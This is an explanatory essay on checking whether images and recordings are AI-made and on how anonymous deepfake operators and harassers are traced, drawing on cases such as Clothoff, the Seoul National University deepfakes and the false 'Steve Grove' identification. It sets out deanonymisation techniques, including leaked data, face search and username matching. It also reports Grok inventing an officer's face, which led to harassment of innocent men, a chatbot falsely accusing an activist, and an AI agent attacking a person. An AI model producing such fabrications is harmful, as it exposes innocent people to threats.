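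A mark on an image is strong evidence that AI was used to generate or edit it, which is less than people often assume it shows. Full Fact's *AI-generated image of Jeffrey Epstein ‘alive in Tel Aviv’ circulates online* found that Google's reverse image search labelled that image "made with Google AI". The label covers editing as well as generation, so retouching a real photograph with Google's AI can give it the same mark. A propagandist could do this on purpose to discredit a genuine picture.

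In Ukraine, a picture of flames at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery spread alongside authentic photographs after an attack. OpenAI's tools indicated that it carried a SynthID mark, and Facebook and Instagram restricted posts containing it, according to The Kyiv Independent. The fire was real. AI editing can also do damage without any intent to deceive. *KI-Foto im US-Senat* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reported that a US senator displayed a "sharpened" picture of a fatal shooting in Minneapolis in which an officer had no head. AI sharpening also made the pictures of the masked officer in Nairobi unreliable.

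### The picture of Merz with Epstein

In September 2026 an X user posted another fake picture of Merz with Epstein, in which the two men were hugging. Malashenko traced it to posts from July, whose German caption placed the scene at an investor event held by the investment firm BlackRock in New York on 17 June 2014. The early copies also displayed a case number and a document number, as if they came from American investigators' files.

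Malashenko gave an early copy to Google's chatbot, Gemini, and asked it to look for a SynthID mark, which it found. Gemini was checking for a signal that Google's own systems had added, whereas Grok's answer in the Kyiv embassy case was a guess. Using an early copy also makes sense, because each round of cropping and compression can weaken the mark.

The mark alone could not rule out that someone had edited a real photograph, so the other checks were needed. Neither number matched anything on US government websites or in the nearly 3.5 million pages the Department of Justice has released about Epstein. A search for Merz's name there returned one document, which alleged that he had attended an international forum in 2008 and contained no such picture.

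The evidence from BlackRock is weaker. Its press release about the 2014 event did not mention either man, but press releases rarely list every guest. Merz did not join the firm until 2016, but he could have attended an investor event without working there. Together, the false file numbers, the watermark and the absence of credible reporting make it almost certain that the picture is not a real photograph. The file numbers are the strongest evidence against the story of where the picture came from, and the watermark is the strongest evidence that AI was involved.

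Tereszcuk (2026), in *Fact Check*, another Lead Stories article, covered a similar picture of European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. It too carried made-up case and document numbers, but OpenAI's Verify tool found a SynthID mark that pointed to OpenAI. An investigator therefore has at least two companies' tools to try. The matching layout might suggest that one person made both pictures, but it is easy to copy, so it is only a lead.

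Public records can expose a fake even without a watermark. A viral image of European leaders waiting in a White House corridor showed von der Leyen and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in skirts or dresses, when both had worn trousers to the meeting, according to Full Fact's *Image of European leaders waiting in White House corridor isn’t real*. The error proves the image false but doesn't establish that AI was involved, because a person with ordinary editing software could have made the same mistake.

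Professional fact-checkers solved these cases, and volunteers wrote the mistaken Kyiv note. But the Merz check required no warrant or special access, and a careful volunteer could have repeated every step, probably in an afternoon.

### Detection software

Many images and most cloned voices have no readable watermark, so investigators often turn to programs that estimate whether AI made a file. These programs learn statistical differences between real and generated examples. Hive, a commercial detector, rated the Melania Trump picture 98.8% likely to contain AI-generated or deepfake content. That score is the chance that the picture is fake only if the program's scores match how often it is right about pictures of that kind, which outsiders can rarely check.

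*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, collected from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well a program separates fakes from real items, the best open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on earlier academic test sets. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched trained forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have both changed since then, so the exact figures are out of date, but the cause of the drop remains, because detectors learn from past fakes and people keep making new kinds.

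Even a good detector will produce many false alarms if most of the pictures it checks are real. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures, and a volunteer uses it to check 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake. It will flag 90 fakes and 45 real pictures, so one flag in three will be wrong. If half the pictures were fake, only about one flag in 19 would be wrong. A detector is therefore most useful on a picture that already looks doubtful for some other reason.

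Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of the essays to AI. The best detectors have improved greatly since. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared detectors on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI-written counterparts, and one commercial program almost never mistook one kind for the other. Volunteers can't assume that a free detector is equally good.

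### Looking and listening

Most people are bad at spotting fakes unaided. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5% (uncertainty range 48.9% to 62.1%), which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was about 62% for audio and about 53% for images. Many of the fakes were cruder than today's, so people may well do worse now.

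People often mistake cloned voices for real ones, which would have mattered at Pikesville. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners real and cloned voices. Listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and correctly recognised a cloned voice as AI only about 60% of the time. Familiarity with a colleague's voice might help, but a teacher's recognition of the principal on a recording is weak evidence that the recording is real.

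Expertise doesn't fully protect against this either. Indicator quotes a 2026 New York Times profile in which Farid, after more than two decades in digital forensics, had stopped trusting his own eyes and was failing his own tests. Experts can still use forensic tools, but a volunteer who points to odd fingers or strange shadows is relying on the kind of visual judgment that Farid no longer trusts in himself.

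Writing is a partial exception. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked people to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were AI-generated. The majority vote of five frequent users of AI writing tools was wrong about only one article. Some volunteers presumably have this skill, and Shambaugh may be one of them. But that result came from five people voting on whole articles, which is much easier than one person judging a short anonymous message.

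### When the laboratory cannot tell

At a press conference in May 2025, the South Korean YouTube channel HoverLab played a recording in which a voice that sounded like the late actor Kim Sae-ron described dating the actor Kim Soo-hyun while she was a minor. Kim Soo-hyun's side called the recording an AI fake and filed criminal complaints. In August police sent a clip to the National Forensic Service, the state laboratory, which replied in November that it could not tell whether AI had been involved. *Police End 7-Month Probe Into Kim Sae-ron Audio* (Kang, 2025) reports that the file was not the original and contained a lot of noise.

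The missing original mattered because audio laboratories look for faint irregularities, such as breaks in the background sound or frequencies that a voice generator handles badly, and copying, compression and noise can hide them. Kim Soo-hyun's lawyer said that police had submitted only the few minutes heard at the press conference and had never obtained the full recording. The head of the channel, Kim Se-ui, maintained that he had a file of 47 or 48 minutes and that AI could not have edited it.

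Police later concluded without the laboratory that the recording was fabricated. They relied on its distribution trail, the existence of conflicting versions, witness statements and signs that someone had also altered chat messages, according to The Korea Times' *AI-fabricated witch hunt against Kim Soo-hyun may be 1st of many* (2026). The Korea Times' *Conflicting recordings bring new twist to Kim Soo-hyun controversy* (2026) summarises a report by the broadcaster MBC that the informant who supplied the recording had approached Kim Soo-hyun's agency about a month earlier, allegedly seeking money for a version in which the relationship did not begin when she was a minor.

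Contradictory versions of one conversation are strong evidence that at least one is false, but much weaker evidence that AI was involved, since an impersonator or an audio editor could also have produced them. The police could not say with absolute certainty that anyone had manipulated the file, yet the article on the "witch hunt" states as fact that AI generated it. The article also overstates the recording's effect on public opinion, citing as support a count of 2,026 news articles from 10 to 17 March 2025, about seven weeks before the press conference.

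A volunteer would have been stuck at this point for longer than the police were, because only the few minutes from the press conference were public. The conflicting version was in private hands, and the witnesses had no duty to talk to a stranger. Prosecutors indicted Kim Se-ui in June 2026 on charges including defamation, and accuse him of distributing an AI-manipulated recording. He denies all the charges, and the court held its first hearing on 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *Kim Soo-hyun testifies in trial of YouTuber accused of spreading false allegations* (2026). Police have cleared Kim Soo-hyun of violating the Child Welfare Act.

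## How an anonymous person is traced, and cases where it worked

A forensic test can show that AI made a picture, but it can rarely identify the person who requested it. To find that person, investigators look for links between the anonymous activity and a real identity, such as a bank account, a company filing, an old email address or a school class. The number of links depends mostly on what the person is doing. A website that sells fake nudes has to let customers find it and collect their money, and both leave records. Someone who sends a former classmate one picture from a throwaway account leaves far fewer records. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh sold nothing and gave the agent its own accounts, which helps explain why readers found so little about the operator.

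Paid journalists have used registers, payments and leaked data to expose people who run services. Victims and activists have caught individual harassers, mostly by working out who had access to the pictures or by winning the harasser's trust.

### What each trace can link

| Trace | What it can link | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and hosting records | Several websites to one owner or manager | Unrelated sites share servers, and owners can hide or invent their details |
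| Company registers | A company to the people it declared as directors and owners | A director may only be lending a name |
| Payment trails | A service to the account that receives its money | The account may belong to a go-between |
| Reused usernames and email addresses | Two accounts to one person | Common names recur by chance, and anyone can copy a name |
| Leaked account data | A username to an email address or a real name | The details may be old, false or altered |
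| Face search | A face to other pictures of a similar face | The closest match may be a stranger |
| Undercover contact | An account to a person who turns up or gives something away | People boast and lie, and several may share an account |

Domain and company records work best together. Registrars know who registered a web address but usually hide the details, so investigators compare the sites' design, servers, archived versions and the companies named in the small print. Kolina Koltai, a senior researcher at Bellingcat whom Mantzarlis and Silverman interviewed for their Indicator podcast, combines domain tools, company registers and archived page code to connect websites and find their owners. A register entry may then give a director's age and country of residence, but the company supplies this information itself, and the listed director may not be the person who runs the business.

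A reused username is stronger evidence that two accounts belong to the same person when the name is rare. Accounts named "crabfan" on two sites probably belong to different people, but accounts that share a string of fourteen odd characters probably belong to one. A shared email address is stronger evidence, since only one person normally controls it, although many sites let users sign up with an address they don't own.

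Investigators can apply the same method to leaked data. Criminals who break into a website often steal its list of users, and copies circulate for years. If one stolen list pairs a username with an email address and another pairs that address with a real name, together they link the username to the name. Leaked data only partly fit the definition of open-source investigation, because many people can find them but using them may be illegal, depending on the country. Investigators usually can't ask the hacked company whether an entry is genuine.

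Face search turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for other photographs whose numbers are close, whereas the reverse image search that fact-checkers use finds earlier copies of the same picture. Face search can help when an offender has appeared on camera, but a close match may be a look-alike, so it is at best a lead. It is little help in identifying the maker of a sexual deepfake, because the face in the picture is the victim's. Using it on an AI-generated profile picture is dangerous, because the face belongs to nobody and every person it finds is a stranger.

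### AnyDream's founder

Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) shows how these traces can be combined when a person has been careless. AnyDream was a Californian service that let users put a real person's face into AI-generated pornography. The payment company Stripe bans adult material, so AnyDream sent its paying customers through a website posing as a hiring network for remote workers, which led them to a Stripe account in the name of AnyDream's founder.

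The founder had left several other traces. The chief administrator of AnyDream's server on Discord, a chat platform, went by "noOne". In April 2023 he gave his first name there and said that he wanted to stay fairly anonymous. He later gave customers a personal email address, and when Bellingcat entered it on PayPal's website, the founder's name and photograph appeared. Records in Alameda County, California, listed him as the registrant of the business name AnyDream. PayPal, Stripe and the county had collected their information separately, so an error in one's records would not have carried over to the others.

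AnyDream replied that the founder had left and that new owners, whom it refused to name, had kept his name on the Stripe account by mistake. The company said the new owners had taken over in November, but Bellingcat pointed out that the disguised route to Stripe was in use by 10 October and that the administrator's account had called it "my temporary solution" that same month. The email about the founder's departure also came from an account in his name, two hours after the administrator's account had dealt with a customer. The company said it had taken control of the email account. The evidence is therefore very strong on who ran AnyDream in October 2023 but weaker on who ran it at the end of November, because the operator could have changed while the service, the accounts and the old traces stayed the same.

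### Clothoff's disguised payments

Clothoff is one of the best-known services that use AI to "undress" photographs of real women. In February 2024, Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* connected it with three similar services, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. The sites had nearly the same layout, and some Undress addresses redirected visitors to Clothoff. One dedicated server hosted 35 addresses with names like Clothoff and Undress. Other servers hosted some of the sites alongside thousands of unrelated ones, which isn't evidence of a connection.

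Bellingcat then traced the payments. Most payment companies refuse to process sales of fake nudes, so Clothoff's sales staff told customers in chat to buy a video game key from a particular seller on G2A, a large online games marketplace. Once a customer had paid, Clothoff credited them with coins for making the images. Other payments went through a website disguised as a computer repair business. Clothoff and DrawNudes also directed cryptocurrency payments to the same Coinbase account. This is probably the best evidence that the services belonged together, since competitors are unlikely to pool their income, even if they copy each other's web design.

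Bellingcat could easily check these findings by following the same steps as a customer and then asking the companies involved. G2A suspended the sellers and said it would report them to the authorities in the countries where their companies were based. Skinsback, a site that let customers pay with video game items, closed Clothoff's account.

Connecting the sellers to a person was harder. One seller's G2A profile named a company in Delaware, and a second seller's named a company in New Zealand. The same entrepreneur, a Russian living in Spain, was chief executive of the first company and held 96 of the 100 shares in the second. Two sellers that lead to the same man are much better evidence than one. He did not answer Bellingcat's questions, and Bellingcat wrote only that he "may be behind" the network. That caution seems right, because someone whose companies took payments for Clothoff could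 have been its owner, a partner or a contractor who handled the money for a fee.

The company names on the sites were the weakest evidence. Clothoff's main site listed an Estonian company. Bellingcat found its owner in the Estonian register and named him. He did not reply before publication. A year later he told Bellingcat that the site was using the company's name without permission, that the company had never owned the sites or taken money from their users, and that he had helped The Guardian identify the people responsible. Bellingcat added his statement to the article.

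His explanation is plausible, because the people behind these sites made up other credentials. They sent an interviewer a picture of a Clothoff chief executive that seems to have been AI-generated. A gaming site linked to DrawNudes displayed the name of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which told Bellingcat it had nothing to do with the site. Operators willing to do that might well use a small Estonian company's name too. The published evidence doesn't settle the matter, since a guilty owner would also deny involvement. But a company name in a website's footer should never have counted for much on its own, because the site's operators chose what to put there.

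### MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was the biggest website for sexual deepfakes until it closed in May 2025. That month Bellingcat, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the Danish newspaper Politiken and the Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet named a man as a key figure behind it. In a summary of its own work (*Bellingcat*, Online Journalism Awards), Bellingcat says he was identified through his digital footprint across leaked databases. It calls him "a key figure" in one place and "the man behind" the site in another. The first claim is easier to prove, because leaked data can connect an administrator's account to a person but are much less likely to rule out other people with equal control.

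The German news magazine Der Spiegel had said in January that it had identified the operator as a 36-year-old hospital worker in Toronto. If the newsrooms worked independently and identified the same man, their findings corroborate each other.

The summary also notes that the site shut down for good after Bellingcat approached the man for comment. That may be why it closed, but according to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, the site's closing notice attributed the shutdown to a loss of data and a service provider's permanent withdrawal. 404 Media could not establish which provider it was or why it had left. The article also described the operator as still anonymous, so the site closed before the four newsrooms published the name, and publication can't have been the cause.

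That leaves at least three possibilities: the approach for comment frightened the operator, pressure from somewhere else drove the provider away, or the notice was accurate and the timing was a coincidence. The first seems quite likely, because an operator who has just learned that reporters know his name has good reason both to stop and to give another explanation. But even if the approach caused the closure, the closure would be poor evidence that the newsrooms had the right man, because an operator might also close a site on hearing that reporters were about to name one of his associates.

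### When the list of suspects is short

Victims of individual harassers seldom have a payment to trace, but many can list the few people who could have taken or seen a particular photograph, which can make up for a lack of other evidence.

Suppose the culprit is one of a million people, and an investigator has a clue that fits the culprit and, by chance, one in every thousand others. About a thousand innocent people will fit. A second, independent clue of the same strength leaves about one innocent person besides the culprit, so choosing between them is a coin toss. A third such clue makes an error unlikely. In a class of 30, one clue is enough as long as the culprit is in the class, because the chance that it also fits an innocent pupil is only about 3%.

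Kim, the high school teacher who suspected that waiting for Twitter's data would take too long, had a short list of suspects. Asia Business Daily's *Police Reluctant... Teacher Victim of Deepfake Catches Perpetrator Themselves* describes what appears to be her case. One police station told the teachers that X rarely responded and might take months, and a second did not accept the case. The teachers recognised the classroom from the background of the photographs. They then used the angle of each picture to find the one seat from which someone could have taken them all, which pointed to a pupil.

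The reasoning is good because each photograph might have been taken from several seats, but only one seat fit all of them. It assumes that nobody else sat there when the pictures were taken, which a seating plan and a timetable could help to check. The seat identifies the photographer, but somebody else could have made the fake nudes that appeared two days later, although that is unlikely if the same account posted both. The teachers took their conclusion to the police, who had the power to test it, and the pupil later faced charges.

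Another Korean teacher reasoned in a similar way but could not identify anyone. A student told one of her colleagues about deepfakes that used the teacher's face. She was certain that a pupil had made them, because the source photograph had only ever been in a class group chat used for remote lessons during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to The Korea Times (2024), she gave her pupils a week to confess, but nobody did. She then went to the police, who closed the case without finding anyone. The photograph may well have come from the chat, but that clue applied equally to everyone in it and to anyone a pupil had forwarded the photograph to, and she had no second clue to narrow the list. Given that evidence, she was right not to name anyone.

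### The Seoul National University case

The best-documented case in which private investigation led to convictions for deepfakes began in 2021 at Seoul National University in South Korea. Women who had studied there, including Ruma, received Telegram messages containing sexual images with their faces and taunts from someone who seemed to know them.

The police did little at first. Asia Business Daily's *Seoul National University Version of 'N-bunbang' Exposed* reported that one victim was told Telegram cases were hard to investigate. The victim filed a complaint and learned six months later that the police had suspended the case because they could not identify a suspect. A Korea JoongAng Daily editorial, *Stop digital character assassination*, reported that victims had gone to four police stations, all of which turned down their complaints.

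The victims first tried to find the sender themselves. They noticed that the faces came from their KakaoTalk profile pictures, including old ones they had since deleted, so the sender had probably known them, or at least had their numbers, for a long time. They compared their phone contacts and found one man who appeared in everyone's. The police dismissed their complaint against him for lack of leads, and prosecutors rejected two appeals. The women then asked a court to order a trial. Only about 1% of such requests succeed, but the Seoul High Court granted theirs.

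Around 2022, victims also approached Won Eun-ji, a member of the group that had exposed the "Nth Room", a network of Telegram chat rooms whose operators blackmailed women and girls into making sexual material. Won said the victims wanted to use what she had learned in that investigation and her contacts, including in the police. CNN describes her as an activist and journalist and doesn't say whether anyone paid her. Her experience makes her case a poor guide to what an ordinary volunteer could do.

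Won created a Telegram account, posing as a man in his thirties who enjoyed such images, and entered the chat room where they circulated. For nearly two years she talked to its members and gathered information. One of them, a man surnamed Park, eventually asked her persona for a woman's underwear, and Won used the request to draw him out. By then the Korean police's National Office of Investigation had ordered a specialist cyber unit in Seoul to take over the case. On 3 April 2024, at the third arranged meeting, officers moved in on a man at the scene. Won messaged Park's Telegram account and the man's phone rang, linking him to the account.

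That message linked the account to a phone, and the phone to the man holding it, within seconds and in front of police officers. The notification could have been a coincidence, but that was unlikely. Shambaugh's request for a key would also have tested who controlled an account, but in Seoul the man was physically present for the test.

The ringing phone did not show who had made the pictures. Police concluded that Park had distributed 1,852 fake photographs and videos, most of them made by another graduate, surnamed Kang. The two had met on Telegram and did not know each other, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seoul National University Version of 'n번방' Spreads to Law School*. Police traced Kang after Park's arrest. Some of the pictures came from the internal server of a company that made graduation albums, and only that year's law school graduates could have obtained them. As in Kim's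 classroom, the clue worked because so few people had access. But it led to Kang, who had supplied the pictures, and anyone who used it to identify the sender would have accused the wrong man.

Investigators confirmed 61 victims, 12 of them from the university. In October 2024 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Park to ten years in prison, as prosecutors had asked, and Kang to four. The Seoul High Court reduced these to nine years and three and a half years in April 2025, citing Park's settlements with some of the victims, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Seoul National University Nth Room' Main Perpetrator's Sentence Reduced to 9 Years*. A third man, also surnamed Park, received five years, later reduced to four and a half.

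### The man the victims had named

The Asia Business Daily's account of the victims' search reads as though the man in everyone's contacts was Park himself, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. If the women had already named Park and a court had already ordered his trial, nobody would have needed to lure him to a meeting to identify him.

Other evidence also suggests they had named someone else. Asia Business Daily's *Seoul National University Deepfake Perpetrator Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* reports the trial court's finding that the victims had suspected all their male acquaintances until the arrests. ABC News quoted one victim who had no meaningful memory of the two men from her university among those arrested. In an interview carried by NZCity, Ruma recalled only a few brief encounters with one of them, who was about ten years older. She said she was relieved that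 she no longer had to suspect every man in her department.

Prosecutors did put another graduate of the university on trial, a man surnamed Han, as Asia Business Daily's *Prosecution Appeals 5-Year Sentence for Park Mo* reported in August 2024. A court acquitted him, according to the same paper's *'Seoul National University N-bunbang' Accomplice in 20s Gets Reduced Sentence*. Han is the only defendant from the university whose part in the case isn't explained by the undercover operation or the album photographs, so he is the most likely candidate for the man the victims had named. But none of these articles makes that connection, so it remains an inference.

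If it is correct, the victims' investigation kept the case going after the police had given up, but it also led to the trial of a man whose guilt the prosecution could not prove. The officers who dismissed the complaint may have been right to doubt that he was the sender, but they may also have been wrong to stop looking.

The women compared the people whose numbers they had saved, which could miss the culprit. KakaoTalk can show a woman's profile picture to someone who has saved her number, even if she has never saved his. A man who had collected the women's numbers from a student group would have seen every picture without appearing in any of their contact lists. The comparison also assumed that one person had obtained all the pictures, but Park and Kang exchanged them. When those assumptions fail, the one name that all the women share may belong to a sociable classmate who was not involved.

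The women at least gave the name to the police, prosecutors and a court rather than to an online crowd. Being tried is a heavy burden for someone who is then acquitted, but the trial gave him a lawyer, a hearing and a verdict in his favour.

### Entering the room oneself

Victims have also gone undercover without help from an experienced activist. A graduate of Inha University in Incheon learned about a chat room with deepfakes of her when strangers asked whether she was the woman in it. She complained to the police, but they could not identify the operators because Telegram's servers were abroad. She then entered the room herself and gave the police what she found, according to Asia Business Daily's *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate*. A man who had downloaded and distributed her pictures went to prison for a year.

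Her evidence identified one distributor but not the people who ran the room. In what was probably the same case, police arrested 15 people in all, including a man who had given active members administrator rights and kept a spare room ready in case Telegram closed the first. Asia Business Daily's *15 Arrested for Distributing Synthetic Nude Photos of University Alumni* reports that the arrests took a dedicated team of 26 investigators. The first victim came forward in April 2023, and police detained the first of the 15 in March 2024. Identifying a chat room's operators from its messages usually takes a mistake by an operator, a meeting such as the one Won arranged, or data that only the police can demand.

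### What the successful cases have in common

Most of these investigations were slow. Won spent nearly two years in the chat room, and Bellingcat watched Clothoff and DrawNudes change their payment methods over weeks and months. Kim and her colleague probably needed much less time because the classroom connection had already ruled out most people. A longer investigation helps mainly because it gives an anonymous person more chances to make a mistake and lets investigators collect independent traces. AnyDream's founder, for example, appeared in the records of two payment companies and a county office. The Estonian businessman's link to Clothoff, by contrast, rested on a name that the site's operators had supplied themselves. The Estonian register didn't strengthen that link, because it showed only who owned the company, which nobody disputed.

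The strongest cases also include a test that would have failed if the investigators had been wrong. Won's message would have gone to a phone somewhere else, and PayPal would have displayed another person's name or none. The seat in Kim's classroom comes close to this standard, because one photograph from a different angle would have ruled it out. Bellingcat's work on Clothoff passed such a test for the payments, when its researchers followed the links and reached the sellers, but not for the person in charge. Its findings about the money are therefore much firmer than its findings about the people.

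In each of the successful cases, the investigators also gave someone else a chance to correct them. The victims, the teachers and Won went to the police, who could seize a phone or question a pupil. Bellingcat asked the people it intended to name for comment. Asking for comment is a safeguard when an innocent person replies with an explanation that reporters can check. It does little when nobody replies, since a guilty person may be silent on a lawyer's advice and an innocent one may have mistaken the email for spam. The owner of the Estonian company gave his side a year after Bellingcat published his name.

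## How the wrong person gets named

Unlike the Estonian businessman, who could write to a newsroom, someone wrongly named by an online crowd has nobody to write to, and thousands of strangers may repeat the name within hours.

The best-documented misidentifications followed two shootings, a bombing and a riot, none of which was an AI-enabled harm. After a shooting in Minneapolis in January 2026, people hunting for the gunman used AI, so the harm they did to two innocent men was AI-enabled. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 and a shooting at Brown University in 2025, the false accusations were based on ordinary photographs, videos and rumours. The errors of reasoning don't depend on the kind of crime, so they can recur when people look for the maker of a deepfake or the operator of an AI agent, although some clues will differ.

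### An invented face

On 7 January 2026, a masked officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, would not name him. Users of X took frames from a bystander's video and asked Grok to remove his mask. Duke, in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, found several versions of the resulting image, including one that a user had credited to Grok in the caption. Others passed the image off as a photograph. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, quotes a Facebook post asking readers to help identify the man and call the Minneapolis police.

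Grok could not have shown the officer's real face, because the mask hid his nose, mouth and chin from the camera. An image model learns from a huge number of photographs which lower faces tend to go with which eyes, foreheads and lighting. When a user asks it to remove a mask, it generates a lower face that would look natural there. Many different faces would, so another request can produce a different one, which probably explains why several versions circulated.

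The data-processing inequality in information theory is an exact form of this limit. If the masked frame is the only input that depends on who the man is, nothing computed from it can carry more information about his identity than the frame itself. Famous people are an exception, because a model trained on many pictures of an actor might fill in the right mouth below the actor's eyes. Nobody had reason to expect that for a deportation officer, and a user could not have told a correct face from an invented one.

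Each frame of a blurred but uncovered face records some real detail, and forensic software can combine frames to bring out more of it. The AI generators in the Nairobi case did not do this.

Hany Farid, who examined the Pikesville recording, wrote that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details" and can produce a clear image that is useless for identifying anyone, according to MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. Gizmodo compared the unmasked picture to a random photo from the internet. The picture was about that useful, although the eyes and build came from the real video. It was also more misleading than a random photo, because it kept the officer's uniform, pose and surroundings and so looked like evidence from the scene.

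By the night of the shooting, the name "Steve Grove" was spreading with the picture, and MPR News could not establish where the name came from. Hillis (2026) reports in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* that Renée DiResta, an expert on disinformation, thought users had probably run the invented face through reverse image search tools, which returned the name. If so, at least one tool must have searched for similar faces, because Grok had just made up the face and there were no earlier copies to find.

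According to Tuquero, the man in the AI pictures resembles a real Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. This supports DiResta's account. The Minnesota Star Tribune, whose publisher is also called Steve Grove, suspected a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", but a campaign against the newspaper would not have needed a face that resembled a gun dealer in another state. Although the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because several invented faces were in circulation and people look harder for a likeness once they have a name, DiResta's account is still the more probable one.

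If she is right, the AI was a but-for cause of the harm to both men, because without the picture nobody would have had a face to search for. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* records the case and uses the words "reportedly" and "purportedly" to describe Grok's part in it.

Chatbots can also generate false accusations. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) covers a conservative activist's claim that Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the Capitol riot. A volunteer who asks a chatbot who took part in an event may therefore get the name of someone who wasn't there.

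### A shared name

A name identifies one person only if no other plausible candidate shares it. On the morning after the shooting, the gun-shop owner found accusations all over his Facebook pages. He had never been to Minnesota, didn't work for ICE and never went by "Steve". He also told a local newspaper that he had 20 inches of hair. He and his family received threats. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal, which left him one fewer way to answer the accusation.

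The other Steve Grove was easy to find and lived in the right state. Hillis quotes a post about him that began "Let's find his address and whole history", and thousands more followed. At most one of the two men could have been the officer, so anyone who noticed both should have seen that the name was weak evidence. Some accusers changed their accusations instead. After reporters had identified the real officer, people still accused the Star Tribune of covering up the truth, and an X account with more than 155,000 followers linked Grove and his newspaper with "responsibility and complicity" for the shooting.

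Initials are even weaker evidence. During the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, a man in a hat marked "CFD" threw a fire extinguisher at police officers. Internet users read the letters as "Chicago Fire Department" and misidentified him as David Quintavalle, a retired Chicago firefighter. Quintavalle was at home celebrating his wife's birthday, according to NBC Chicago's *‘Needs to Stop:' Internet Users Misidentify Retired Chicago Firefighter as Riot Suspect*. The man in the hat was Robert Sanford, who had retired from the fire department in Chester, Pennsylvania. Fire departments in Cincinnati, Charlotte and many smaller places share those initials, and a department's hat is weak evidence that its wearer worked there.

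### A weak resemblance

Quintavalle's accusers had a second clue. According to his lawyer, someone posted an old picture of him and wrote that he looked like the man in the hat. This added less to the case than it may have seemed to, because the first clue had determined where people looked for the second. Chicago has thousands of serving and retired firefighters, and a crowd searching them for an older man with a similar face will find one whether or not the culprit is among them. The resemblance would have been stronger evidence if somebody had noticed it before knowing that Quintavalle was a firefighter.

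The photograph was also out of date, because Quintavalle had shaved off his beard before Christmas. He kept his receipts, including one from a supermarket visit on the morning of the riot, and his lawyer gave them to the FBI. Meanwhile, callers accused him of murder and someone posted his address online. CBS Chicago's *Former Chicago Firefighter Fights To Clear Name After Being Falsely Blamed* reports that police stationed a car outside his house. Many posts blamed the man in the hat for the death of police officer Brian Sicknick, but the charges against Sanford had nothing to do with Sicknick.

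A friend of Sanford's saw the pictures and contacted the police. Friends recognise a face, a walk and clothes they have seen many times, whereas strangers compare two photographs. Familiarity helps but doesn't rule out mistakes. One of the first people to wrongly accuse Sunil Tripathi after the Boston Marathon bombing had been at school with him.

Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University in Rhode Island, had been missing since 16 March 2013, a month before the bombing. On 18 April the FBI published grainy pictures of two suspects. Within two and a half hours, a former classmate wrote on Twitter that he looked like one of them, according to Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*. Others took up the idea on the discussion site Reddit. His disappearance made him seem mysterious, but had no known connection with the bombing. He had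 died before the bombing, and his body was found in a river on 23 April.

Amateur investigators circulated photographs of two other young men, Salaheddin Barhoum, 16, and Yassine Zaimi, 24, because they had stood near the finish line with bags. Both went to the police voluntarily, and officers told them they were not suspects. Hours later the New York Post put them on its front page under the headline "Bag Men". ABA Journal's *NY Post settles defamation suit over 'Bag Men' headline* describes the settlement that followed. The Post's article, quoted by BuzzFeed News, said that official investigators were passing the pictures among themselves. If so, the police had also wondered about the men, but had ruled them out before publication. The mistake by the Post's paid journalists spread the suspicion further than any single forum user could have.

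On 13 December 2025, a gunman at Brown University killed two students and wounded nine other people. Two days later, an X account posted a photograph of Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian student at Brown, beside a police picture of the suspect. The posts drew hundreds of thousands of views (Cercone, 2025, *Brown University shooting*). The gunman had hidden his face behind a medical mask, so accusers compared the way the two men walked. Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025) reports that some used footage of Kharbouch at a protest. They did not know how many other men of similar build would have walked in much the same way. The same month, The Blaze, a conservative website, retracted an article that had used gait analysis to name a former police officer as the person who planted pipe bombs in Washington on the eve of the Capitol riot.

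Kharbouch was also misidentified partly because of his politics and background. Axios found that popular right-wing accounts treated his being Palestinian, openly queer and outspoken about Gaza as suspicious in itself. None of this was evidence about who had fired the gun, but it made a poor visual match seem convincing to people who already expected a culprit of that kind.

### Repetition taken for corroboration

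The Boston rumour shows how easily repetition can pass for independent confirmation. For hours after the first comparison, Twitter users linked Tripathi with the bombing in only one to three tweets a minute, mostly as speculation. At 2:43 a.m. on 19 April, a user named Greg Hughes wrote that the Boston police had identified the suspects as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. Another user soon attributed the names to the police radio scanner. The number of false tweets rose from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690.

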